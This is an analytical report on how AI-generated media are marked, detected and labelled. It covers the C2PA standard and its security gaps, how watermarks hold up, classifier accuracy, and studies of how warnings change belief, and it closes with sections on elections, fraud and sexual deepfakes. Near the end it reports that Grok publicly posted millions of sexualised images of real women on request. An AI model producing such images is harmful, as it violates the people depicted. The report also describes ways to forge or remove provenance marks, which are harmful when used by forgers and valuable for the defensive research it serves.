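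The ruling was weaker than it looked because, as Aldred reports, Facebook never answered the claim and lost by default. The court therefore didn't have to weigh the arguments about privacy or whether users had agreed to the deletion in Facebook's terms of service. A photographer had to find a lawyer and go to court, but the €250,000 fine was small for Facebook, which took in that much in roughly five minutes at its 2016 revenue of about $27.6 billion.

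IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019) found a modest improvement since 2016. Facebook now kept the creator's name and the copyright notice in Exif, the format that cameras use, instead of removing everything from it. It still deleted all fields stored in XMP, a newer format. The German case may have caused the change, but IPTC gives no reason for it.

IPTC also found that Facebook was writing its own values into two of the fields. One value stayed the same when a tester saved the picture and another user uploaded it again. So Facebook could preserve its own metadata through processing, which makes it hard to believe that technical difficulty explained why it deleted everyone else's.

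### When a gatekeeper gets its way

| Contest | Who controlled the last step | Who bore the cost of adopting | What refusal cost them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blu-ray and HD DVD | Studios and retailers | Sony and Toshiba, through subsidies | Films and shelf space | Blu-ray won in February 2008 |
| HTTPS | Browser makers | Website operators | Warnings to their visitors | 95–99% of Chrome page loads around 2020 |
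| Email authentication | Google and Yahoo | Bulk senders | Undelivered mail | Unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65% |
| Do Not Track | Websites and advertisers | Websites and advertisers | Almost nothing | Most ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control | Websites and advertisers | Websites and advertisers | Enforcement by states | Binding in several states |
| Broadcast flag | Equipment makers | Equipment makers | Nothing, once the court had ruled | Never took effect |
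| Common charger | Phone makers | Phone makers, chiefly Apple | Exclusion from the EU market | USB-C |
| Photo metadata | Social networks | Social networks | An occasional lawsuit | Facebook kept a few fields |

Gatekeepers changed other people's behaviour quickly when they could penalise absence and when compliance was cheap. Both conditions fit in one inequality. Let *q* be the share of a company's audience that a gatekeeper controls, *L* the amount the company would lose if the gatekeeper penalised it in front of its whole audience, and *c* the cost of complying. The company complies if

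*q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a shop earns €20,000 a year from its website, half its visitors use Chrome, and a warning in Chrome would drive away 5% of those visitors. The warning would cost the shop €500 a year, so it would pay up to that much for a certificate and the work of installing it. If the certificate is free and the work costs €80, even a warning that drives away 1%, a loss of €100, is enough to make the shop install one. By offering free certificates, Let's Encrypt made Chrome's warnings more effective without any change in Chrome.

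AI developers are in roughly the same position as that shop. Attaching a manifest costs a large developer very little per file, so even a mild penalty would outweigh that cost. If Instagram and YouTube refused to recommend videos from generators that didn't sign their output, most commercial generators would probably start signing within months. Gmail's rules suggest that two or three platforms would be enough, and that they wouldn't need to wait for a law.

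Platforms are less likely to impose such a burden on themselves. In the table, browser makers and mailbox providers acted without being forced, and most of the burden fell on other companies. When it fell on the gatekeeper, as with Do Not Track, phone sockets and photo credits, the gatekeeper held out until a government made refusal expensive, and little changed where no government did. Displaying AI labels fits this second pattern, because the platform risks annoying its creators and gains little that it can measure. This history suggests that platforms can influence which marks AI developers attach but are less inclined to show those marks prominently.

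A government can impose the missing penalty if it has clear legal authority, if it controls access to a market that companies want to stay in, and if inspectors can recognise a breach. The fine also has to be large compared with the cost of complying, and California's may be too small unless courts count each file as a separate violation.

### Where the comparison with HTTPS breaks down

Supporters of C2PA often hope that Content Credentials will spread as HTTPS did. The early stages look alike, with a technically sound standard, a list of trusted authorities and a slow start. But HTTPS protects two willing parties, such as a bank and its customer, from a third person trying to get between them. When someone passes off the clip of the flooded station as real, the sender is the attacker and has reason to hide the clip's origin.

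For this sender, the cost *c* is much more than the price of a certificate. A manifest that identifies the clip as AI-made defeats the clip's purpose, so the sender loses everything the deception was worth. If the deception was worth €10,000, a penalty that costs the sender €500 in lost views will not persuade them to mark the clip. The penalty might still be useful because it would reduce the audience for unmarked fakes, but it would do so by making all unmarked media less visible, including genuine footage.

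That would be a far heavier burden than browsers placed on websites. Chrome waited until nearly all page loads used HTTPS before it began asking users for permission to load the rest, and by then the median user saw fewer than one such request a week. In July 2026, the Metawatch project found manifests in 0.22% of the news images it checked, so a browser that warned about every image without one would have warned about 998 in every 1,000. As long as fakes were rare, nearly all the photos that drew a warning would be genuine, even if half of all genuine photos were signed.

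The owner of an old website can add a certificate at any time, but the owner of a photograph from 2009 can't have the camera sign it now. An archive could sign a scan of the picture, but the signature would show only who vouched for the scan and when. Browsers faced a small version of this problem with private addresses and exempted them. An exemption for old or unsigned photographs would cover most of the pictures in the world, and forgers would claim it for their fakes.

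Gmail's threshold may be a better model than Chrome's warning. A platform could demand provenance from those who can easily supply it and have something to lose, such as advertisers, channels that earn money, and the AI services themselves, and exempt everyone else. Meta's labelling of advertisements already goes some way towards this. The rule would not catch an anonymous account that posts a single fake, but it would cover many professional producers of AI video while placing little burden on people with old phones.

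The history of HTTPS also shows that people can misread a security symbol. Fraudsters can get free certificates as easily as anyone else, and by about 2020 most phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS. Visitors could see a padlock on a fraudulent page and think the site was honest. Google's researchers found in 2021 that only 11% of the people they studied understood the padlock correctly, and in 2023 Google replaced it in Chrome with a neutral settings icon. W3C's workshop nonetheless proposed an indicator like the padlock for media. People misread the padlock after seeing it for two decades, so they will probably misread a new symbol too, and take "signed" to mean "true".

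Provenance marks are also easier to combine than disc formats. Nobody could make one cheap disc that satisfied both Sony and Toshiba, but a generator can put signed metadata and a watermark in the same file at almost no cost. Its owner doesn't need to guess which will win, so the pressure that ended HD DVD in 46 days is mostly absent. Farrell and Simcoe point to image formats such as JPEG, GIF and PNG, which have coexisted for decades because they suit different purposes. Signed metadata and watermarks also suit different purposes, since metadata carries more detail and watermarks are more durable, and a soft binding acts as a converter between them.

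Network effects are stronger on the reading side. A platform has to install and maintain a reader for each mark, or pay someone who does, and each extra detector adds false alarms, so it will prefer a few marks that cover most files. That favours C2PA, for which anyone can build a reader, and SynthID, which is in more than 180 billion files. It works against the dozens of smaller watermarks on C2PA's list, most of which have neither advantage.

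Google's conduct has matched the theory only in part. Economists would expect it to resist compatibility for two reasons: it owns the largest watermark network, and only it can let others read its image mark. It has limited Gemini's check to its own marks and restricted bulk use of its detector. But it has also licensed SynthID to OpenAI, a direct competitor, and opened a public site that reads several companies' marks. In Katz and Shapiro's theory, a large firm resists compatibility because it would give up an advantage to smaller rivals. Google may have calculated that a rival's use of SynthID adds to Google's network instead, as long as reading the marks in the rival's files still requires Google's detector.

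## Whether the marks hold up against error, removal and forgery

All five views assume the winning mark would be worth having, but some people who handle the files want it to fail.

### Gaps in the C2PA specification

The most detailed criticism of C2PA comes from Golaszewski and colleagues, including a researcher at the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz, who was already publishing criticism of C2PA in 2024. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme. They also built a formal model of C2PA's core protocols to check mathematically whether an attacker could break the properties the standard is meant to guarantee.

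According to the researchers, C2PA makes two security promises: a conforming validator will detect tampering with the manifest, and it will detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. They add three properties they consider essential: the signer and the validator should agree on the signing date, conforming validators should reach the same verdict on the same file, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They conclude that C2PA delivers none of the five.

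The most damaging gap is that C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because a validator that asks an issuer about a certificate reveals which certificate its user is looking at. Yet C2PA allows only this kind of live query and forbids validators from downloading a list of all revoked certificates instead. The researchers argue that downloading the list would reveal less, making C2PA's choice the worse one even for privacy.

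Adam Horshack made a Nikon camera falsely sign a picture. When the picture was tested more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Verifieddit, a second conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

Dates can also be falsified. A time stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time stamp, so an attacker can remove the original and attach another. Validators then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so an attacker who relied on one could make a file look newer but not older, and only until the certificate expired. Footage of last month's flood could still be made to look as if it were from this morning.

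C2PA also lets a signer leave some bytes of a file outside the hash, for example so that people can delete a location later. Anyone can change those bytes without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS location in these unprotected bytes. The researchers changed the location in a Pixel photo, and a conforming validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without a warning.

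Signed files can also stop validating just because they get old. A picture from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than the picture kept validating.

### Flaws in the design and flaws in the products

Some of these failures come from what C2PA permits, and others from what a company did with that permission.

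| Failure | What the specification allows | What the product did |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked certificates still pass | Makes the check optional and forbids revocation lists | Adobe's Inspect reported a revoked signature as valid |
| Replaced dates | Does not tie the time stamp to the signed data | Validators showed the new date without a warning |
| False location | Lets signers leave data outside the hash | Google left the location out, and Proofmode Verify displayed it anyway |
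| Camera signs a picture it did not take | Cannot detect this from a sound signature | Nikon's software did not check where the picture came from |

A careful company can avoid the revocation and location problems on its own by checking for revocation anyway and showing only data that the signature covers, but only C2PA can fix the time stamps for everyone. Finding Nikon's bug required testing the camera, and the conformance programme would probably miss a similar one because, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, it relies largely on companies' own reports and nobody examines the product's source code.

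C2PA does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Its *Security Considerations* lists threats and countermeasures but does not estimate how likely any threat is. The researchers say the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

Microsoft, a C2PA founder, came closest to defending the standard, three months before the critique. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue that C2PA can give high-confidence results when an AI service generates and signs a file on well-protected servers. They don't think a conventional offline camera can do so without a secure chip. Most personal computers are even less secure, because the owner can alter any program on them, including the one that writes the manifest. C2PA version 2.3 lets certificates show how secure the signing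 environment was, but platforms have yet to work out how to explain that to viewers.

C2PA is easiest to secure for AI output from a data centre and hardest to secure for ordinary cameras, which is a problem for Mosseri's proposal to mark real media instead of fakes. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their objections matter less for an AI label in a social media feed, because a forger has little reason to fake a record identifying the flood clip as AI-made and would delete the genuine record instead.

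### How watermarks survive ordinary handling

In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues published the broadest recent test of watermarks and fingerprints. They tested 12 openly available watermarking methods on 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 short videos. They applied 32 routine changes, such as compression, resizing and cropping, and counted how many of the hidden bits a detector could still read. The test did not include SynthID's image watermark because Google has not released it.

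Compression did little harm to the better methods. PixelSeal, a watermark from Meta, kept 98.8% of its bits after ordinary JPEG compression at the setting the researchers rated best overall. Every image still matched its expected key, but only 32% had all 256 bits correct. A few wrong bits don't matter when checking for a particular key, but when a checker has to read an unknown identifier to find a lost manifest, one wrong bit can lead to the wrong manifest or none. TrustMark, which has built-in error correction, recovered the exact identifier from every image at its default strength.

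Cropping did far more harm. With only the central quarter of each picture left, TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than guessing. PixelSeal still read 83% of its bits correctly, and a method that looks for the mark pixel by pixel read 96%. Cropping a widescreen clip to vertical, as the flood clip's editor did, discards about two-thirds of the frame.

Video Seal did much better on video, passing the expected-key test on 92% of altered copies, including cropped and rotated ones. AudioSeal returned its exact identifier from 24% of altered audio copies, while a fingerprint identified 67%. These figures come from a harsher set of changes that includes odd rotations and loud background music, so they don't estimate performance on normal uploads.

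Using both kinds of soft binding helped less than might be expected. On altered images, TrustMark recovered its identifier from 62% of copies and a fingerprint found 61%. At least one of them worked on 69%, compared with about 85% if their failures had been unrelated, because heavy crops, large rotations and screenshots defeated both. A better fingerprint raised the combined figure to 78%, but its developers trained it on data with a non-commercial licence, so a commercial service may not be able to use it.

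This part of the test did not include attempts to erase a watermark. As evidence on deliberate removal, Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 competition, which removed nearly all the invisible marks with little visible damage. They expect sophisticated attackers to defeat even the most robust watermarks, and call legal demands for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" technically infeasible. SynthID may do better than the open methods, but outsiders can't easily test this while Google bans bulk checks. Fábrega and colleagues want governments to help arrange independent assessments of these tools, and SynthID, as the most widely used watermark, seems the obvious one to assess first.

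### False matches and forged marks

TrustMark's error correction helps it recover identifiers but also causes false detections. Its four versions detected a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. The decoder corrects damaged bits to match the nearest valid identifier, and random bits from an unmarked photo are sometimes close enough to one. When Kazempourradi and colleagues instead checked for one expected key, requiring 74 of 100 bits to match, they found no false matches.

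Finding no errors in 85 images rules out a false-match rate above roughly 4%, but it can't confirm a rate of one in a million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would have required 3,688 unmarked images without an error. The one-in-a-million figure therefore still depends on the coin-toss assumption.

Fingerprints can also produce false matches, by accident or because of an attack. In a registry of product photos, the most common accidental matches were near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. With these variants left in and counted as separate works, even the best fingerprint identified fewer than a quarter of altered images. A news agency that registers twenty almost identical frames of one press conference might have the same problem.

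To test deliberate forgery, the team altered unrelated images until the registry matched them to a registered one. The attack succeeded 87% of the time against the fingerprint best at recognising altered copies, with changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. Against PDQ, a simpler fingerprint from Meta, it succeeded only 6% of the time, even with changes four times as large. A system that tolerates many small alterations seems to be easier to force into a chosen match. A forger could get the registry to return a broadcaster's manifest for a fake, but the manifest's content hash would not match the fake. Young and colleagues therefore recommend showing the public only recovered records whose hash matches the file. This protects viewers from falsely matched records, but it also hides the genuine history of every re-encoded clip, which is much of what soft binding was supposed to recover.

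Watermarks have a different weakness, since they can be used to make real media look fake. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that a traditional watermark has to be hard to forge because people take it as a sign that a work is genuine. People take an AI watermark as a warning, so developers concentrate on making it hard to remove. An attacker may not even need to forge one, because an AI tool may add a genuine watermark to real footage after a trivial edit. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They propose using information from the manifest to show where in the picture the edit happened, ideally with a thumbnail of the original.

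### Classifiers and newer generators

Classifiers don't rely on a mark that can be removed, but they can become less accurate on images from newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested twelve detector versions, some off the shelf and some retrained, on images from 33 generators. The table gives the accuracy of two of these versions and the best result from all twelve.

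| Generator | B-Free, off the shelf | FOX | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Midjourney v5 | 98.5% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Z-Image | 75.6% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60.2% | 72.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 72.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% |

Stable Diffusion 1.3 and Midjourney v5 are older generators, and the other three are recent. No detector reached 78% on either of OpenAI's models. The researchers kept all these generators out of their training data, so the table shows how well detectors work on unfamiliar generators, as in the weeks after a release. But Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors would be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Their review of attack research found that deliberate manipulation pushed some detectors below 70% detection and a few below 30%.

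*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) notes that most earlier tests used curated collections. Pictures that spread as evidence for false claims seem to be harder to classify. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 genuine ones from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts. All ten detectors they tested did worse on these images than on average across eight other benchmarks. For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real.

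That last figure suggests that a platform could not reliably fix the problem by running several classifiers and taking a vote. If ten detectors each missed half of the fakes, and their mistakes were unrelated, eight or more would miss the same fake only about 5% of the time. So either the detectors missed far more than half or they tended to fail on the same pictures. In both cases a vote would often give the wrong answer.

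A classifier can still be useful if nobody relies on a single result. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes one that checked every post with more than 500 views on a live service, millions of posts a day. It was 86% accurate on a set of realistic AI images typical of social media, more than 20 percentage points better than ten earlier methods. The service acted on creators who posted large amounts of AI content, not on single posts. It exempted those with high engagement and showed the rest less often to new and infrequent users.

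Grouping posts this way removes most random errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 14% of genuine posts, and the service acts only when at least half of a creator's last twenty posts are flagged. If the errors were independent, the service would wrongly act against about one in 7,000 creators who never use AI. The real rate would be higher, because a photographer's style may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. This approach suits a campaign against mass-produced AI video, but not the detection of a single fake.

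Young and colleagues also warn that fakes that get past a very good detector can do more damage than those that get past a mediocre one, because people trust a detector more when it is right more often.

### When the signed record and the watermark disagree

The EU's Code asks AI providers for both a signed record and a watermark, but software usually checks them separately, and they can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an open model, watermarked them with PixelSeal, and attached a valid manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program and didn't mention AI. C2PA's rules allow this because they don't require a signer to disclose that AI made the original.

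Both checks passed. The watermark detector identified the image as AI output, while the Content Credentials Verify website showed it as edited by a person. When the researchers attached an accurate manifest instead, the site reported that AI had made the image. The site's only warning in either case was that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the team had signed with its own test certificate. A certificate from C2PA's trust list would remove that warning.

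The team then wrote a simple program that compares the two signals. It sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, including pictures that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. However, the team controlled both the marking and the checking, and used one unusually durable watermark. If the watermark had not survived, only the misleading manifest would have been left, and the program would have had nothing to compare it with. The team also didn't test the systems that platforms run.

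This result exposes a gap in Microsoft's advice. Under the procedure that Young and colleagues propose, a validator that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash need not look for a watermark. A file like the ones Nemecek's team made would therefore pass if a trusted tool had signed it. To catch the contradiction, a platform has to check both the manifest and the watermark every time, so it needs access to the watermark detectors. The table lists what the platform could then reasonably show.

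| Signed record | AI watermark | What the platform could show |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | Nothing about origin |
| None, or invalid | Found | AI generated or edited at least part of this |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found or not found | An AI label, with the tool and the edited area |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Not found | Who signed it and which edits the record lists |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | Both findings, and a note that they conflict |

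In the last case the platform should avoid the word "fake". A designer may have opened an AI picture whose manifest was already missing and signed an honest record of the edits made since. A photographer may have used an AI tool to remove a lamppost before opening the file in another program. The conflict is still a good reason for a moderator or journalist to look more closely, and the platform should at least not present the picture as a person's unaided work.

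### Generators that add no mark

All of this assumes someone put a mark in the file. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), people can now run capable generative models on consumer devices without a cloud account. The provider's usage rules and logs don't cover models run this way. Nemecek's team used an open model and switched off its built-in watermark so that it wouldn't interfere with theirs.

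Reliable figures for the share of AI media that comes from such models do not seem to exist. An earlier survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which Nemecek's team cites, found that only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. But it counted generators rather than pictures, and a few popular services probably produce more pictures than hundreds of obscure ones combined.

The September audit allows a rough estimate of the largest share of deepfakes that could come from models on people's own computers. Platforms labelled about 65% of the fresh test files that contained a machine-readable signal, but only 33% of the deepfakes on risk-related topics that people had posted carried a label. If all those labels came from marks, about half of the deepfakes arrived with a readable one. If creators added 40% of the labels themselves, as they did on Instagram and TikTok overall, that share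 falls to about 30%. So perhaps 50% to 70% of these deepfakes reached the platform without a readable mark. The share from models on people's own computers must be smaller, because the unmarked files also include some that lost their marks on the way and some from commercial tools that never add one. The sample had only 43 deepfakes, so the range could easily be off by fifteen points in either direction.

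### Casual users and determined forgers

Some people conclude from this evidence that marks help because most users never try to remove them, while others conclude that marks fail in the cases that matter most. Both can be true of the same system. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI videos, 900 come from people with nothing to hide and 100 from people trying to deceive. If platforms label 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, they label 550 videos. The platforms could truthfully report 55% coverage even though 90 of the 100 deceptive videos had no label.

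The more hopeful conclusion depends on people not bothering to remove marks. That is plausible, since removal takes some effort and most people who make a cartoon or an advert gain nothing from it, but there seems to be no good measurement of how many people remove them. The second conclusion has firmer evidence, from the watermark-removal competition and from generators that add no mark.

The person who makes a clip and the person who misuses it are often different people, so users don't divide neatly into honest ones and forgers. Someone might generate a clip of a flood as a joke and leave its watermark alone, and a stranger could then repost it as news without knowing the watermark exists. Marks can catch this kind of deception without either person's cooperation. A durable watermark suits this case better than a signed record, which the first upload may delete. Marks are much less likely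 to stop a fraudster who plans the whole operation and chooses the generator.

Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks to measure how much AI content a platform or archive contains, instead of judging single files. They compare this to testing wastewater, which can track a disease through a town without diagnosing anyone. Suppose a music service finds watermarks in 12% of new uploads. If 60% of AI-made tracks carry a readable mark, about 20% of uploads are AI-made. If only 40% do, about 30% are. AI-made tracks without a readable mark no longer lead to wrong verdicts about individual musicians, but they still distort the total, and nobody knows how many there are.

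Trends are easier to interpret than totals as long as the share of AI media that carries a mark stays about the same, which it hasn't so far. When OpenAI began adding SynthID to ChatGPT's images in May 2026, a service counting SynthID marks would have recorded a jump even if people had generated no more images than before.

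## What each outcome would do about the harms of synthetic media

A mark may prevent some harm even if a determined forger can avoid it. How much it prevents depends on who makes a fake, where it spreads, and whether it causes harm by deceiving viewers or in some other way. The contest between standards could have at least five outcomes, some of which could occur together.

- Platform labels: Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and the others each keep their own rules, detectors and labels, roughly as they do today.
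- Open metadata: websites and platforms stop deleting C2PA records, and browsers and phones display them the same way everywhere.
- One watermark: nearly all large AI developers adopt one company's mark, most likely Google's SynthID, and everyone relies on that company's detector.
- Authenticated capture: people come to treat a camera's signature as the test of a real photo.
- Legal minimum: laws require several marks in every commercial AI file, as the EU's Code does for its signatories, and make platforms read them, as California's law will.

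### Political and crisis deception

Two weeks before the US midterm elections, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns had spent almost nothing on such ads in the previous cycle. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame inconsistent state laws. The ads they had counted by early October cost an average of about $470,000 each, so the sponsors should be easy to identify.

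Not all of these ads are deepfakes. The examples in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) include a board game with a "Death to America" card, which few viewers would mistake for news footage. But a legal minimum could reach the deceptive ads without new technology, because a campaign can be identified and has a budget and something to lose. Platforms could also reach them by requiring advertisers to disclose AI use before buying an ad.

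Covert operations are harder to counter with marking. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Image labels would not have exposed the operation. An editor with a text watermark detector might have caught some of the stories, but OpenAI did not mark ChatGPT's text until October and lets few people use the detector.

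Voters who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real may not get much help either. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those the chatbots had generated themselves.

Much visual deception doesn't involve AI. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Rijsbosch and colleagues analysed five years of X posts that had received Community Notes and reported that only 11% of the notes referred to AI generation. The share may be higher now, but the five-year figure suggests that perfect marking of AI media would leave most of these posts unaffected. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler also write in *Beyond Credibility* that crude edits and real videos in a false context are more common than deepfakes.

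For example, if someone reposted the genuine footage of the 2019 flood as today's, a watermark detector would correctly find nothing. Open metadata or authenticated capture could show the real date, if the 2019 camera had signed the file and nobody had deleted the record.

Marks are better suited to the AI-made clip of the flooded station when a stranger reposts it as news. If one watermark became the standard, any platform with access to the detector could label the clip, as long as the generator had added the mark.

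### What a warning does to belief

Labeling a fake is only useful if viewers then discount what they see. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit, in a bar, that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others a version with another actor's face swapped in. A control group saw the real video with background noise covering the incriminating words.

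Before the video, some viewers read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest read nothing. The third experiment used a British sample and an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. The table gives the share of viewers who concluded from the video that the person had done the act it described.

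| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video of the official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Real video of the influencer | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the control group, 10.4% judged the official guilty on the basis of the video. The deepfake added about 76 percentage points to that share without a warning and 37 points with the specific one, so the specific warning removed roughly half of its influence. The groups were small, and only 34 people saw the deepfake of the official after a specific warning. The true share who would judge the official guilty after that warning, measured at 47.1%, could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

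Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the result. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 52 of the warned viewers accepted that the video was a deepfake, and 54% of those still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

A better objection is that the official doesn't exist. People judge film characters guilty although they know the film is fiction, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Viewers would also know more about a real politician, which might make a fake easier to dismiss.

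In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two much larger experiments, with 1,250 people in each, though again with a fictional case. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and all except a control group then watched a deepfake of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed above the control group's.

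In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half of the video's effect. The researchers suggest that people may keep using a discredited explanation of an event when they have no other. Viewers in these experiments saw the warning alone on screen for at least five seconds, so a small "AI info" label in a feed would probably do less.

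Fact-checks may do even less to repair a politician's reputation than to correct false beliefs. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks failed to repair the emotional damage. The clips showed extreme changes in politicians' positions, so subtler fakes might have different effects.

Marks on video could also lead liars to switch to another medium with little loss of effect. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfakes on 443 people. The videos planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. But they were not consistently more effective than the same story in plain text.

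### Fakes without a label

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled media. If viewers expect a platform to label AI media, they may take an unlabelled fake for a real photo. Three groups of researchers have tested this, and their results partly differ.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI-made images, half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on every AI image. For the last group, the labeling was wrong on a third of the posts. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

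With a label on the image, people correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims illustrated with AI images, compared with 82.1% without one. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made photos. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The group that saw wrong labels also relied on them.

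The old flood footage is a real video, so it correctly has no AI label, and the labels on other posts could make its false caption more believable.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, studied whether people believed that the event in a picture had really happened. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images. One group saw three of the six AI images labelled "AI-generated", and another saw three labelled "Misleading". Each label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019.

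That gain is harmful only if fakes receive it. Among the unlabelled pictures, genuine ones gained 0.024 and AI-made ones 0.011, and the second gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The sample was also too small to show that the two gains differed. On this evidence, labels may mostly make people trust real photos more, which would be a benefit. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some of the AI media also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

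The German figures allow a rough test of when partial labelling does more good than harm. If *s* is the share of fakes with a label, and unlabelled fakes gain the full 0.019, the average fake's perceived authenticity changes by

−0.091*s* + 0.019(1 − *s*).

Labels reduce trust in the average fake if *s* is above about 17%. With the smaller gain of 0.011, the threshold is 11%. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that *s* was 33% for deepfakes on risk-related topics. At that level, trust in the average fake falls by 0.017, about a fifth of the drop if every fake were labeled.

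The result can reverse for people who deliberately avoid marks. If only 10% of their fakes receive a label, the average rises by 0.008. The formula assumes that the boost to unlabelled pictures is the same at every level of coverage, but it could grow as labels improve and people learn to rely on them. A legal minimum could then reduce the number of unlabelled fakes but make those that remain more convincing.

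### Impersonation fraud

In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup sent scammers about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were deepfakes. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, a figure that includes scams that did not involve AI.

Most of the five outcomes would do little about scam calls that use cloned voices, because a phone call has no file to carry a C2PA manifest and no feed where a platform could show a label. A watermark in a cloned voice might survive a phone line, but someone would have to check for it during the call. Apple, Google and Samsung could build such a check into their phones, though owners would have to accept software that analyses their conversations. Companies also use AI voices for legitimate calls, so a warning that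 the voice is synthetic wouldn't show that the caller is a criminal. And a fraudster can clone a voice with software that adds no mark.

Political deception can reach people this way too. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

Encrypted voice notes are also difficult to check for a mark because the messaging company can't read them on its servers, so the app or the phone would have to check them after delivery. Hanging up and calling the person back on a known number works whether or not the voice is marked, and it requires no agreement between companies.

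Platforms have more control over fraudulent ads, such as a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. They take payment from the advertiser and can inspect the video before anyone sees it, as Meta now does when it scans ads for AI. They should reject these ads instead of labelling them, since Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that a labelled video would still sway many viewers.

### Sexual deepfakes

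A sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Around New Year 2026, people on X asked Grok to undress women in photos, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Viewers could tell without a detector that AI had made the images, because Grok's name was on the posts.

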